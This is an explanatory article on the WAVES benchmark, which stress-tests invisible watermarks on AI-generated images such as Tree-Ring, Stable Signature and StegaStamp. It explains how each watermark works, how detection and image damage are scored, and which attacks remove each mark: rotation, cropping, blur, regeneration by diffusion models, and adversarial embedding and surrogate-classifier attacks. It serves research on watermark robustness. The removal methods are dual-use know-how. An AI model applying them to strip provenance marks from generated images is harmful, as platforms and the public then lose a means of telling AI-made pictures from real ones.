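# WAVES: a benchmark for the robustness of image watermarks

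## Image watermarks and how they were tested before 2024

WAVES (Watermark Analysis via Enhanced Stress-testing) is a benchmark for invisible image watermarks, which are signals in an image that a detector can read but people do not notice. It measures how well a watermark survives attempts to damage it and how much each attempt degrades the image. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), most of them at the University of Maryland, built it because earlier studies had each tested watermarks in their own way, and nobody could compare the results. In *WAVES*, they used it to test the watermarks Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp.

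People first used image watermarks to prove that a picture was theirs. Image generators created two more uses, detection and identification. Detection means deciding whether an image carries the watermark, and so whether it came from a particular generator. For identification, the company that runs the generator gives each user a different hidden message, so that it can later work out who made a harmful or misleading picture. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, note that China mandates watermarks on AI-generated content and that the European Union's AI Act includes machine-readable watermarks among its transparency requirements.

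The alternative is to look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the best such detector they knew of caught half of all generated images while wrongly flagging about 1 in 100 others. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million of them.

Most watermarks follow the same scheme. The owner of the generator embeds a message m in the image. People may then crop or compress the image, or try to remove the watermark. To check an image later, the owner uses a decoder to extract a message m′ and compares it with m. The two rarely match exactly after an edit, so the owner sets a threshold for how close they must be, one that an unmarked image would seldom reach by chance. To identify which user generated the image, the owner compares m′ with every user's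 message and picks the closest.

### Three places to put a mark

Tree-Ring and Stable Signature both depend on how a latent diffusion model makes a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from an array of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and removes the noise in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Running all those steps on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an encoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller array, and a decoder, which turns that array back into a picture that looks nearly the same. Together they are a form of variational autoencoder, or VAE. At a common compression factor of 8 per side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a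 grid of 64 by 64. Diffusion runs only on these small arrays, known as latent representations, and the decoder then produces the pixels in a single pass.

This leaves three places for a watermark: the starting noise, the decoder and the finished picture.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the watermark in the array of random noise from which the model generates a picture. The method takes the array's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. It overwrites the random values in a small disc around the centre with a key, a set of concentric rings with one constant value along each ring. It then transforms the array back, and the model generates the picture as usual. The method draws the ring values from a Gaussian distribution because the model is designed to start from Gaussian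 noise, and a key that departs too far from it could change the pictures.

The rings make the watermark robust to rotation. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and a ring rotated about its centre doesn't change. This works even though the rings are in the starting noise and the rotation is applied to the finished picture, after denoising. Wen and colleagues also tested a key of random values without rings. After a rotation, their detector scored 0.486 with that key and 0.935 with the rings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

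To read the mark, the owner has to get back to the noise. The owner passes the picture through the VAE encoder and then runs the diffusion process in reverse. This is possible because Tree-Ring uses DDIM, a sampling method that adds no fresh randomness along the way. The owner can retrace its steps approximately, on the assumption that neighbouring steps change the array by similar amounts. The prompt is normally unknown at this stage; Wen and colleagues left it blank and still recovered the noise well enough. The last step is to take the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and compute its average distance from the key:

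d = (1/|M|) · Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|, summed over the positions i in M

Here M is the set of positions in the disc, k is the key and y is the transform of the recovered noise. If d falls below the threshold, the owner declares the image watermarked. The noise recovered from an unmarked image should be ordinary Gaussian noise, so the owner can also calculate how often a match this close would arise by chance.

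Tree-Ring needs no training and never alters a finished picture. The mark appears only as small differences in the layout of the scene, but only someone who holds the model can check for it. Wen and colleagues left open how many distinct keys the method could support, which matters a great deal for identification. The later paper *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), citing a study called RingID, reports that Tree-Ring has trouble distinguishing different keys, so few keys are usable.

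Fernandez and colleagues put the Stable Signature watermark in the decoder so that there would be no separate watermarking step to skip. When a watermark is added after generation, anyone who runs an open-source generator can leave that step out.

The method has two phases. In the first, the researchers train a pair of networks, one of which hides a string of bits in a picture while the other, the extractor, reads the string back after a random edit such as a crop or JPEG compression. They discard the first network and keep the extractor. In the second phase they fix a signature of 48 bits and adjust the VAE decoder until the extractor reads that signature in whatever the decoder produces. The adjustment minimises a sum of two penalties:

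L = Lₘ + λLᵢ

Lₘ grows when the extractor gets bits wrong. Lᵢ grows as the image differs more from what the original decoder would have produced, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor, and it does not change the diffusion process.

Reading the mark is simpler than reading Tree-Ring's. The owner runs the extractor and counts the bits that match the signature. An unmarked image should match about half of them, like 48 coin tosses, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that it passes any given threshold. The extractor's raw output on unmarked images was skewed and correlated, which would have made this calculation wrong, so Fernandez and colleagues had to correct for it. To identify users, the owner gives each one a copy of the model with its own signature. With N users, an accidental match is about N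 times as likely, so the threshold has to rise. To keep false alarms at one in a million, the owner must require 41 matching bits out of 48 for a single signature and 44 for a thousand signatures.

*StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) presented a way to hide web links in printed photographs so that a camera could read them. It was not designed with AI-generated images in mind. An encoder network takes a finished picture and a 100-bit message and adds a faint pattern to the picture, from which a decoder network recovers the message. The two networks were trained together with simulated distortions between them (perspective warp, blur, colour changes, noise and JPEG compression), so the encoder had to learn to hide the bits in a form that survives printing and photographing.

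This training seems to account for most of the method's robustness. A version that Tancik and colleagues trained without any distortions handled noise and colour changes surprisingly well, but failed immediately under warping, blur or any level of JPEG compression. The full version recovered 98.7% of the bits on average across 1,890 photographs of printed and displayed images. The added pattern is sometimes visible in large smooth areas, and longer messages make it more noticeable, which is why the researchers settled on 100 bits. Because StegaStamp works on finished pictures, it can mark any image, whether or not a model generated it.

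### Scoring a detector

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked images that a detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked images that it flags by mistake. A looser threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. Researchers write "TPR at 1% FPR" for the share of watermarked images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 1 in 100 unmarked ones.

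AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from strict to loose, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. However, most of this area comes from false positive rates that no company would accept. In tests by Wen and colleagues, DwtDct, an older watermark used as a baseline, had an AUROC of 0.974 on unedited images but detected only 62% of them at 1% FPR. The two measures can also rank methods differently. On average across unedited images and six kinds of edit, the ring key had the highest AUROC of the three Tree-Ring keys in that paper but the lowest TPR at 1% FPR, although the TPRs were close (0.694 to 0.715).

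Bit accuracy is the share of a message's bits that the decoder gets right, and pure guessing scores about 0.5. It is easy to compute, but because it uses no unmarked images, it does not measure false alarms. It also does not translate directly into a detection rate. When Fernandez and colleagues combined a crop, a brightness change and JPEG compression, Stable Signature's average bit accuracy was 0.92, or about 44 of 48 bits. Under the same edit, they detected 65% of images at a false positive rate of one in a billion and identified the right user among 100,000 only 40% of the time.

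### From StirMark to 2023

Complaints about inconsistent tests are much older than image generators. Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, observed that many papers had presented "robust" watermarks since the early 1990s and that no two used the same criteria. They proposed a common procedure that gives each watermark a score out of 20. The tester embeds the watermark as strongly as possible without annoying the viewer, applies a fixed set of distortions to the marked images, and awards points for each distorted copy whose watermark is still readable. The distortions came from StirMark, a program whose first version dates from November 1997, according to the information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0*.

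Kutter and Petitcolas also recommended ROC curves and graphs of attack strength against image quality. Much of what a good test needs had therefore been described by 1999, but a year later Petitcolas, in *Watermarking schemes evaluation*, still called the lack of benchmarking "blatant". The list of attacks included compression, rotation, cropping, filtering, printing and scanning, but no attack in which a generative model redraws the picture.

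An, Ding and colleagues compared how six papers tested image watermarks. Three of the papers introduced StegaStamp, Stable Signature and Tree-Ring. The other three, all from 2023, are about attacks: *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues), *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi and colleagues) and *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (Lukas and colleagues). The comparison groups attacks into distortions (ordinary edits such as rotation or blur), regeneration (passing the image through another generative model, which redraws it almost unchanged) and adversarial attacks (small pixel changes computed to mislead a neural network).

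| Paper | Attacks | Kinds of attack | Images per dataset | Source of unmarked images | Score | Quality measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tancik and colleagues | 5 | distortion | 1,000 | none | bit accuracy | 3 |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 12 | distortion, regeneration | 5,000 | none | bit accuracy | 3 |
| Wen and colleagues | 6 | distortion | 1,000 | same generator | TPR at 1% FPR | 2 |
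| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | distortion, regeneration | 500 | none | bit accuracy | 3 |
| Saberi and colleagues | 2 | regeneration, adversarial | 2,500 | real images | AUROC | 0 |
| Lukas and colleagues | 10 | distortion, adversarial | 1,000 | real images | TPR at 1% FPR | 3 |

A company choosing between StegaStamp and Tree-Ring in 2023 could not directly compare their published results, because StegaStamp reported bit accuracy, Tree-Ring reported a true positive rate, and neither can be converted into the other. Tree-Ring has no bit accuracy because its key is a pattern of continuous values. The table simplifies slightly, since Fernandez and colleagues also reported detection rates for Stable Signature. However, they calculated the matching false positive rates from the binomial formula, while Wen and colleagues counted false alarms on actual images for Tree-Ring. With 1,000 unmarked images,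 a threshold at a 1% false positive rate depends on about ten of them, so a much stricter test would have needed a larger sample.

The edits also differed, sometimes in strength and sometimes in kind. Wen and colleagues compressed their images more heavily than Fernandez and colleagues did. Rotation was among the six edits used to test Tree-Ring but not among the five distortions used to test StegaStamp. The choice of unmarked images may also matter, because a detector may score real photographs differently from unmarked images made by the same generator as the marked ones. The same threshold would then give a different false positive rate.

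Image quality is the weakest point in these tests. Saberi and colleagues did not measure it at all. Most of the others did, but the column of quality measures makes their testing look more thorough than it was. Tree-Ring's two measures compare generated images with real ones and with their prompts, and StegaStamp's three compare the marked picture with the original. Both sets measure the watermark's effect on the picture, and neither covers the picture after an attack. Fernandez and colleagues came closer by plotting bit accuracy against image damage for a few deliberate removal attempts. According to An, Ding and colleagues, however, none of the six papers tested detection and quality together over a range of attack strengths. Without such a test, a reader cannot tell whether an attack that removes a watermark also ruins the picture.

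## How WAVES tests a watermark

An, Ding and colleagues posted their paper in January 2024 as *Benchmarking the Robustness of Image Watermarks* and later added the benchmark's name to the title. At ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, they presented it as a poster at the workshop on privacy regulation and also at R2-FM, a workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models. The June revision of the preprint adds tests of two more watermarks, DwtDct and MBRS. MBRS is a neural-network method trained to withstand JPEG compression. ICML, another machine-learning conference, published *WAVES* in its proceedings in July.

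Two of the eleven authors, Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, had also helped create Tree-Ring, so WAVES is not a fully independent test of that watermark. This is less of a concern because the benchmark exposed serious weaknesses in Tree-Ring.

In *WAVES-Models*, Furong Huang's lab at the University of Maryland released nine trained surrogate detectors, three for each watermark, under the permissive MIT licence. These are classifiers that stand in for the real detector in some of the attacks. The release's description refers users to a GitHub repository for the code. In August 2026, the lab's *WAVES* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed only the detectors and the paper, and a notice still said that data would be "released soon". Anyone who wants to repeat the tests may therefore have to regenerate the images.

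### The pictures

WAVES needs marked images to attack and unmarked images to measure false alarms. An and colleagues took 5,000 prompts and 5,000 reference images from each of three collections. DiffusionDB holds images people generated with Stable Diffusion, along with their prompts. MS-COCO holds captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and the third collection holds images from OpenAI's generator DALL·E 3. The researchers chose the images by aesthetic score, so they are not a random sample of what people photograph or generate. For each watermark, they then produced as many marked images as there were reference images.

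WAVES takes its reference images from outside the generator under test, unlike Wen and colleagues' tests of Tree-Ring. An and colleagues consider this harder for the detector and more realistic, which seems right for a platform that has to check photographs and pictures from many generators. But they slightly overstate how separate the sources are when they call them entirely independent, because the generator under test and the models behind DiffusionDB were all versions of Stable Diffusion.

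### Twenty-six attacks

An and colleagues call any change to a marked image an attack, even if the person making it has no interest in the watermark. Their 26 attacks consist of 12 distortions, 6 regenerations and 8 adversarial attacks.

| Attacks | Number | What happens to the image | What the attacker needs to know or have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distortions | 8 | Rotation, cropping, erasing a patch, brightness, contrast, blur, noise or JPEG compression | Nothing |
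| Combined distortions | 4 | Several of these edits at once | Nothing |
| Single regenerations | 4 | Another generative model redraws the image | Usually nothing; the original prompt in one attack, and the generator's VAE encoder in one version of another |
| Repeated regenerations | 2 | A diffusion model redraws the image several times | Nothing |
| Embedding attacks | 5 | Small pixel changes shift the image's latent representation | The generator's VAE encoder in one attack; any public encoder in the other four |
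| Surrogate-detector attacks | 3 | Small pixel changes mislead a stand-in classifier | Sample images and the means to train a classifier |

Distortions matter because images go through them all the time, as when a website compresses an upload. Each combined attack applies several edits of one kind (moving parts of the picture, changing its light, or degrading it) or edits of all three kinds. An and colleagues kept the edits milder than those in many earlier papers. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, had tested Stable Signature on crops that removed 90% of the picture, which few people would do if they wanted to pass it off as their own.

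A regeneration attack uses either a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, or a VAE, which compresses the image and rebuilds it. Both reconstruct the kinds of image features they learned in training, which don't normally include a faint hidden signal. More noise or stronger compression damages the watermark more, but also changes the picture more.

An and colleagues added two variants of the diffusion attack. One, which they call rinsing, repeats the diffusion process. The other gives the model the prompt that produced the original picture, which is realistic because the attacker may well be the user who typed it. They also tried rinsing an image and then cleaning it up with a VAE, but left these combinations out of the ranking. For the diffusion attacks, they used an older model than the one that had generated the pictures, which makes sense because someone with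 an equally good generator that adds no watermark could make a new picture instead.

An embedding attack changes an image's pixels to push its latent representation as far as possible from the original, while limiting each pixel to a small change. It can defeat a detector that starts from this representation, as Tree-Ring's does. The attack is most direct when the attacker has the generator's own VAE encoder, which An and colleagues call the grey-box setting. They consider it realistic because many companies train their own diffusion model but reuse a public VAE. The other four attacks each use a different encoder, taken from an image classifier, a model that matches pictures with text, or one of two other VAEs. The attacker then relies on the change carrying over to the generator's encoder.

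In a surrogate-detector attack, the attacker trains a classifier to imitate the secret detector and then makes small changes to an image until the classifier gives the wrong answer. The hope is again that the real detector will make the same mistake. An and colleagues trained the classifier in three ways:

- **On marked and unmarked pictures from the same generator.** Saberi and colleagues had used this setting. It gives the classifier the cleanest comparison, but the attacker can hardly get unmarked pictures from a company that watermarks everything.
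- **On marked pictures from the generator and real photographs.** Anyone can collect these. However, the two sets differ in many ways besides the watermark.
- **On marked pictures from two users with different messages.** The attacker needs no unmarked pictures at all, and two accounts could supply the data.

The two-user attack, which is new in WAVES, depends on comparing two different messages, so it wouldn't work if a generator put the same mark in every image. Companies might want to give each user a different message for identification, but doing so also gives attackers training data.

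In all 26 attacks, the attacker doesn't know the watermarking method and can't submit images to the real detector to learn from the results. WAVES leaves out the adaptive attacks of Lukas and colleagues, which require knowledge of the method, because An and colleagues wanted attacks that an outsider could carry out. A company should still be careful about relying on a good score, because a watermark could survive all 26 attacks and fail against someone who knows how it works.

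### Why TPR at a 0.1% false positive rate

The benchmark's main measure of detection is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, written TPR@0.1%FPR. An and colleagues chose such a strict threshold because false alarms are particularly harmful in this setting, where a detector could label a photographer's real picture as AI-generated.

AUROC can hide this problem. For example, a detector might score 5% of unmarked images above every marked image and the rest below every marked image. Its AUROC would be 0.95, because a random marked image would outscore a random unmarked one 95% of the time. Yet a threshold that flags only 0.1% of unmarked images would be higher than every marked image's score, so the detector would miss all the marked images.

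An and colleagues have several objections to bit accuracy. It weights all errors equally, although a cluster of wrong bits may do more harm than the same number spread out. It depends on the cut-off the decoder uses to separate 1s from 0s. It can also overrate a decoder that favours 1s if most of the message is 1s. They also object that it doesn't measure computing cost or image quality, but neither does TPR. The more serious problem is still that it doesn't account for false alarms.

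P-values look more promising because they work for any kind of message, including Tree-Ring's rings. Let ω be a message drawn at random and D the distance between two messages. With m and m′ again standing for the owner's message and the recovered one,

p = P( D(ω, m′) < D(m, m′) ),

calculated on the assumption that the image has no watermark. This is the chance that a random message would be closer to the recovered one than the owner's message is. A small p is evidence of a watermark.

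Flagging every image with p below 0.001 would produce a 0.1% false positive rate if this calculation were exact, but the calculation depends on assumptions about what a decoder returns from unmarked images. These assumptions can be wrong, as Fernandez and colleagues found before they corrected Stable Signature's extractor. The methods also use different kinds of message and different statistical tests, so the same p-value threshold could be strict for StegaStamp and lenient for Tree-Ring. An and colleagues avoid these problems by setting each detector's threshold from its scores on unmarked images.

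This approach needs many images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 5,000 reference images of one dataset produce only 5 false alarms, so the few highest-scoring images determine the threshold, and a different sample of 5,000 might have moved it. By the usual statistics for such small counts, the actual false positive rate of a threshold set this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.2%. Small differences in TPR between two watermarks may therefore mean little, especially on a single dataset.

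An and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to evaluate watermarks at such a low false positive rate. That is fair only for rates measured by counting false positives on actual images, since Fernandez and colleagues had already used the binomial formula to report results at one in a billion. Counting needs fewer assumptions than the formula, but measuring rates much below 0.1% this way would require a far larger sample.

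### One score for damage to the picture

An attack is of little use if it ruins the picture, so WAVES also measures image quality. An and colleagues tried ten metrics and kept eight. They dropped the other two, Watson-DFT and CLIP-Score, because these hardly responded to the damage that most of the attacks did. The remaining metrics fall into four groups:

- **Similarity to the original.** PSNR, SSIM and NMI compare the attacked image with the original. PSNR, for example, is based on the average squared difference between their pixels.
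- **Distance between sets of images.** FID and CLIP-FID compare the overall statistics of the attacked images with those of the originals, using features that a neural network extracts.
- **Perceived difference.** LPIPS also uses a neural network's features, but compares one image with another, and aims to match how different they look to people.
- **Quality of the image itself.** Two further models rate how attractive a picture is and how many visible flaws it has. The metrics are the changes in these ratings after the attack.

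These metrics use different scales, and for some of them a higher number means a better picture. An and colleagues first reverse the order where necessary, so that moving up the scale always means more damage. They then look at each metric's values across all the attacked images. The value at the 10% quantile, which only the least damaged tenth of images beat, becomes 0.1. The value at the 90% quantile becomes 0.9. In between, the conversion for a raw value x is

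s = 0.1 + 0.8 · (x − q₁₀) / (q₉₀ − q₁₀),

where q₁₀ and q₉₀ are the two quantile values. They average the results within each group and then average the four groups. The result is the normalized quality degradation, and lower is better. It can exceed 1 for very heavy damage.

As an example with invented values, suppose PSNR, which falls as damage grows, is 35 at the 10% quantile and 15 at the 90% quantile. An attack that leaves a PSNR of 25 is halfway between them, so it scores 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.5. Suppose the other metrics give the scores below.

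| Group | Invented scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | PSNR 0.5, SSIM 0.4, NMI 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Distance between sets | FID 0.2, CLIP-FID 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Perceived difference | LPIPS 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Quality of the image itself | attractiveness 0.1, flaws 0.2 | 0.15 |

The attack's normalized quality degradation is 0.30, the average of the last column. Averaging all eight metrics directly would give 0.325, because the three similarity metrics would have more weight. Grouping gives LPIPS a quarter of the total weight and PSNR a twelfth.

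An and colleagues found that the eight metrics ranked attacks in nearly the same order, which they illustrate with Tree-Ring on DiffusionDB. This supports combining the metrics into a single score, which would be misleading if they disagreed about which attacks do the most harm. The score is only relative, however. A score of 0.3 places an attack among the other attacks in WAVES but does not show whether a person would notice the damage. If the researchers had included many more destructive attacks, the same picture would have scored lower.

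The score may also overstate how much image quality an attacker loses by rotating or cropping. A picture rotated by a few degrees can look fine, but its pixels no longer line up with the original, so PSNR drops sharply.

### From plots to rankings

For each watermark, An and colleagues plot TPR@0.1%FPR against normalized quality degradation. They run most attacks at several strengths and plot a point for each strength. These points usually form a falling curve, since stronger attacks lower detection but damage the image more. The most dangerous attacks are near the corner where both values are low.

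To rank the attacks, they compare four numbers in a fixed order:

1. the quality degradation at the point where TPR falls to 0.95;
2. the quality degradation at the point where TPR falls to 0.7;
3. the average TPR over all strengths;
4. the average quality degradation over all strengths.

A lower value means a stronger attack on every criterion, and a later criterion matters only if attacks tie on the earlier ones. Values within 0.01 of each other count as a tie. An attack ranks last on the 0.95 TPR criterion if it never brings TPR down to that level, and first if even its weakest version brings TPR below it.

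This order gives a lot of weight to the first small drop in detection. Suppose one attack lowers TPR to 0.94 at a quality degradation of 0.20 but can go no lower. Another reaches 0.95 at a degradation of 0.25 and then cuts TPR to 0.05 at 0.30. The first attack is weaker but ranks higher, although most people who want to remove a watermark would choose the second. The average TPR is therefore useful alongside the rank, but it depends on which strengths the researchers chose to test. For one regeneration attack, the average also mixes attackers with different knowledge, because one version uses the generator's own VAE encoder and others do not. An and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds or quality metrics might change the ranking.

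WAVES compares watermarks on a radar chart with seven axes, two for distortions, two for regenerations and three for adversarial attacks. Each axis shows a watermark's average TPR under one type of attack, excluding attack strengths with a quality degradation of 0.8 or more. An and colleagues treat the area inside a watermark's outline as its overall robustness. The values on the axes are more informative than the area, which can change if the axes are reordered. The area also gives adversarial attacks more influence than distortions because they have more axes.

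### Scoring identification

For identification, WAVES measures accuracy, the share of images that the owner assigns to the right user by picking the user whose message is closest to the one recovered from the image. An and colleagues simulated services with 100, 1,000 and one million users. Adding users makes the task harder because more messages lie close to the right one, so a small error in the recovered message is more likely to make the owner pick the wrong user.

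The plots and rankings work as they do for detection, with this accuracy in place of TPR. For the ranking, An and colleagues lowered the two thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.4.

Identification accuracy does not measure false alarms. The procedure always names the closest user, even if the image came from somewhere else and has no watermark. Before using it to accuse someone, a company would have to establish that the image was watermarked and set a limit on how poor a match it would accept.

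## What WAVES found in 2024

The three watermarks failed under different attacks. Small computed changes to the pixels often removed Tree-Ring, regeneration removed Stable Signature, and rotation was the main problem for StegaStamp. The table gives the TPR@0.1%FPR from *WAVES* for 11 of the 26 attacks, averaged over all strengths of each attack and the three image collections. Damage is the normalized quality degradation, which varied slightly between watermarks.

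| Attack | Damage | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.62–0.65 | 0.375 | 0.594 | 0.357 |
| Cropping | 0.45–0.46 | 0.332 | 0.995 | 0.540 |
| Blur | 1.20–1.22 | 0.563 | 0.000 | 0.414 |
| JPEG compression | 0.26–0.28 | 0.929 | 0.793 | 0.998 |
| Single diffusion regeneration | 0.30–0.33 | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.943 |
| Repeated diffusion regeneration (longer version) | 0.44–0.48 | 0.443 | 0.000 | 0.909 |
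| VAE regeneration | 0.34–0.35 | 0.832 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Grey-box embedding attack | 0.23–0.25 | 0.448 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Surrogate: marked and unmarked images from one generator | 0.10–0.15 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Surrogate: marked images and real photographs | 0.05–0.11 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Surrogate: two users' marked images | 0.08–0.14 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On the radar chart, StegaStamp covered the largest area, Tree-Ring the second largest and Stable Signature the smallest. The individual figures are more useful than this ranking, which doesn't hold for every attack. The adversarial attacks that removed about half of Tree-Ring's marks hardly affected Stable Signature.

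### Why small changes defeat Tree-Ring

Tree-Ring's detector starts from the image's latent representation, and embedding attacks deliberately introduce errors there that affect every later step. When the attacker had the generator's own VAE encoder, Tree-Ring's average TPR was 0.448, and the strongest versions of this attack brought its TPR close to zero.

The average ranged from 0.888 to 0.953 with the four other encoders, so the attack transferred only partially. The most effective of the four was a VAE trained on the same images as the generator's VAE.

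The surrogate-detector attacks damaged the picture even less. All three classifiers could tell their two sets of training images apart almost perfectly, but only two led to a working attack. The attack based on the third, which was trained on marked images and real photographs, had no effect on Tree-Ring's detection rate. An and colleagues think this classifier learned to distinguish photographs from generated pictures, which doesn't require finding the watermark. For each of the other two, both sets of images came from the same generator, so the classifier had to rely on differences that came from the starting noise. Of these two, the two-user attack is more worrying because it needs only two accounts.

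An and colleagues also tried to use a surrogate detector for forgery, by changing unmarked pictures until the surrogate classified them as marked. The real detector found no watermark in them, even after the largest changes allowed. To find out why, the researchers compared the recovered noise before and after a successful watermark removal. The rings had vanished, but the rest of the noise had also changed, by about half as much on average as the ring area, so the attack had disturbed the whole latent representation without isolating the key.

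That is enough for removal, because many disturbances push the recovered noise too far from the key. Forgery is harder because the attacker has to produce nearly the right values throughout the ring area. The failure of this one attack doesn't show that Tree-Ring is hard to forge in general, especially for someone who knows the method.

Attempts to frame another user failed for the same reason. The two-user attack was supposed to turn the first user's mark into the second user's, but it mostly erased the mark, and the owner then attributed the picture to someone else. With 100 users and the strongest attack, the owner named the intended victim 0.7% of the time, compared with the 1% expected from picking a user at random. The result is therefore no evidence of targeting, though An and colleagues see it as a possible direction for targeted attacks.

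### The dispute over regeneration

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proposed Tree-Ring as a defence against their own regeneration attacks. In their tests, the owner still detected 99.4% to 100% of the marked images after regeneration. An and colleagues explicitly disagreed, and measured an average TPR of 0.612 after a single diffusion regeneration, and 0.510 and 0.443 after the two attacks that repeat the regeneration. Giving the diffusion model the original prompt made almost no difference (0.601). The October 2024 revision of Zhao and colleagues' paper cites WAVES but still describes Tree-Ring as resilient.

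Zhao and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in WAVES, and used 500 images per dataset. They also reported one strength for each regeneration attack on Tree-Ring, while WAVES averages over several strengths, some much higher. Strength can't explain the whole gap, because even the mildest diffusion regeneration in WAVES, which added less noise than Zhao and colleagues' version, brought the TPR below 0.95. WAVES's stricter threshold is a more likely explanation, although the teams also used different diffusion models to redraw the pictures.

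A later analysis supports this. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, derived a limit on how far an attack can move the recovered key from the original one. In simplified notation,

distance ≤ G · D · (1 + A) · r.

Here r is the error in an unattacked picture, which arises because working back to the starting noise is inexact. G, D and A are the most that generation, detection and the attack, respectively, can magnify a small difference. The owner detects the mark if the distance is below a threshold R. A lower false positive rate requires a smaller R, so detection tolerates less added error from an attack. If R is smaller than r, the owner may miss marks even in unattacked pictures.

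In Yeh and colleagues' tests of Tree-Ring, stronger edits moved the recovered key further from the original. Some edited images that passed at a 1% false positive rate would have failed at a lower one, so both earlier results may be right. Tree-Ring can survive mild regeneration if the owner accepts one false alarm per 100 unmarked images, but it is much less reliable at one per 1,000. A platform that checks millions of real photographs needs the stricter threshold, so the WAVES figures are more relevant to it.

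### Why regeneration removes Stable Signature but not StegaStamp

After a diffusion regeneration, Stable Signature's average TPR was 0.001, no better than flagging images at random at the same false positive rate. An and colleagues explain that Stable Signature's decoder writes the mark as it produces the pixels. A regeneration attack produces new pixels with a different decoder, which doesn't write a mark.

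This explains why the new picture gets no new signature, but not why the original signature disappears. StegaStamp's mark also passes through the attacker's encoder and decoder, yet its average TPR was 0.909 to 0.943 after diffusion regeneration and 1.000 after VAE regeneration. The difference probably comes from how strong the two marks are and how the researchers trained them.

A theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows why strength matters. Suppose an attacker adds random noise to an image's latent representation and then reconstructs the picture. Whatever detector the owner uses, the share of marked images it misses is at least

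Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − LΔ/σ ).

Δ is the size of the watermark's change to the image, L is how much of that change reaches the latent representation, and σ is the amount of noise. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If LΔ/σ is 1, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% must miss at least 98% of marked images. If the mark is three times as strong, the minimum falls to 54%, or to 25% with a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker can compensate for a stronger mark by adding more noise, but this also changes the image more.

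StegaStamp makes unusually large changes to pictures. Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of about 28 between original and marked pictures, against 38 to 42 for three other watermarks (a higher PSNR means a smaller change). They attribute part of StegaStamp's resilience to these larger changes, and also noticed blurring in the marked pictures. Some of its good performance in WAVES therefore comes from altering the picture more. The benchmark's quality score leaves out this harm because it measures only the harm from the attack. The theorem is little help with Tree-Ring, which changes the layout of the whole picture and so has a very large Δ.

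Adversarial attacks had little effect on Stable Signature or StegaStamp. Stable Signature's average TPR was at least 0.997 under each of the eight attacks, and StegaStamp's was 1.000. Their detectors are separate networks that have little in common with the VAEs and classifiers that the attackers used, so changes designed to work on those models didn't work on the detectors.

### Ordinary edits and the ranking

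All three watermarks withstood changes to brightness and contrast and the erasing of a patch, with every average at least 0.997, but they did not withstand rotation, where the highest average was 0.594. Cropping often defeated Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, and even the mildest blur defeated Stable Signature. An and colleagues' conclusion that all three are relatively robust to distortions therefore holds for only some of the distortions they tested.

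Each of the three watermarks had near-perfect scores on some edits and very low scores on others. Averaging over the eight single distortions hides these failures and makes the watermarks look almost equally robust, with means of 0.77 for Tree-Ring, 0.78 for Stable Signature and 0.79 for StegaStamp.

The damage scores help to show which failures matter. Blur lowered StegaStamp's TPR to 0.95 only when the damage reached 0.85, and few people would want a picture that damaged. Rotation lowered it to 0.95 at a damage of 0.42, and the score may overstate the harm that rotation does. But StegaStamp's TPR was still above 0.95 under the mildest rotation in WAVES, which is already larger than most people need to straighten a photograph.

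Despite these figures, WAVES ranks single diffusion regeneration, with and without the prompt, joint first among attacks on StegaStamp and rotation fifth. WAVES ranks attacks first by the damage needed to bring TPR down to 0.95, which was 0.33 for regeneration and 0.42 for rotation. But regeneration never brought TPR down to 0.7, while rotation did so at a damage of 0.50 and had a far lower average TPR. The ranking is therefore misleading here for someone who wants to know which attack removes the most marks.

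Two further watermarks, DwtDct and MBRS, showed similar patterns. MBRS withstood JPEG compression, which its designers had trained it to resist, and also withstood noise and adversarial attacks. It was vulnerable to rotation, cropping, blur and regeneration. DwtDct failed under regeneration and most distortions but was relatively robust to adversarial attacks.

### Identifying one user among a million

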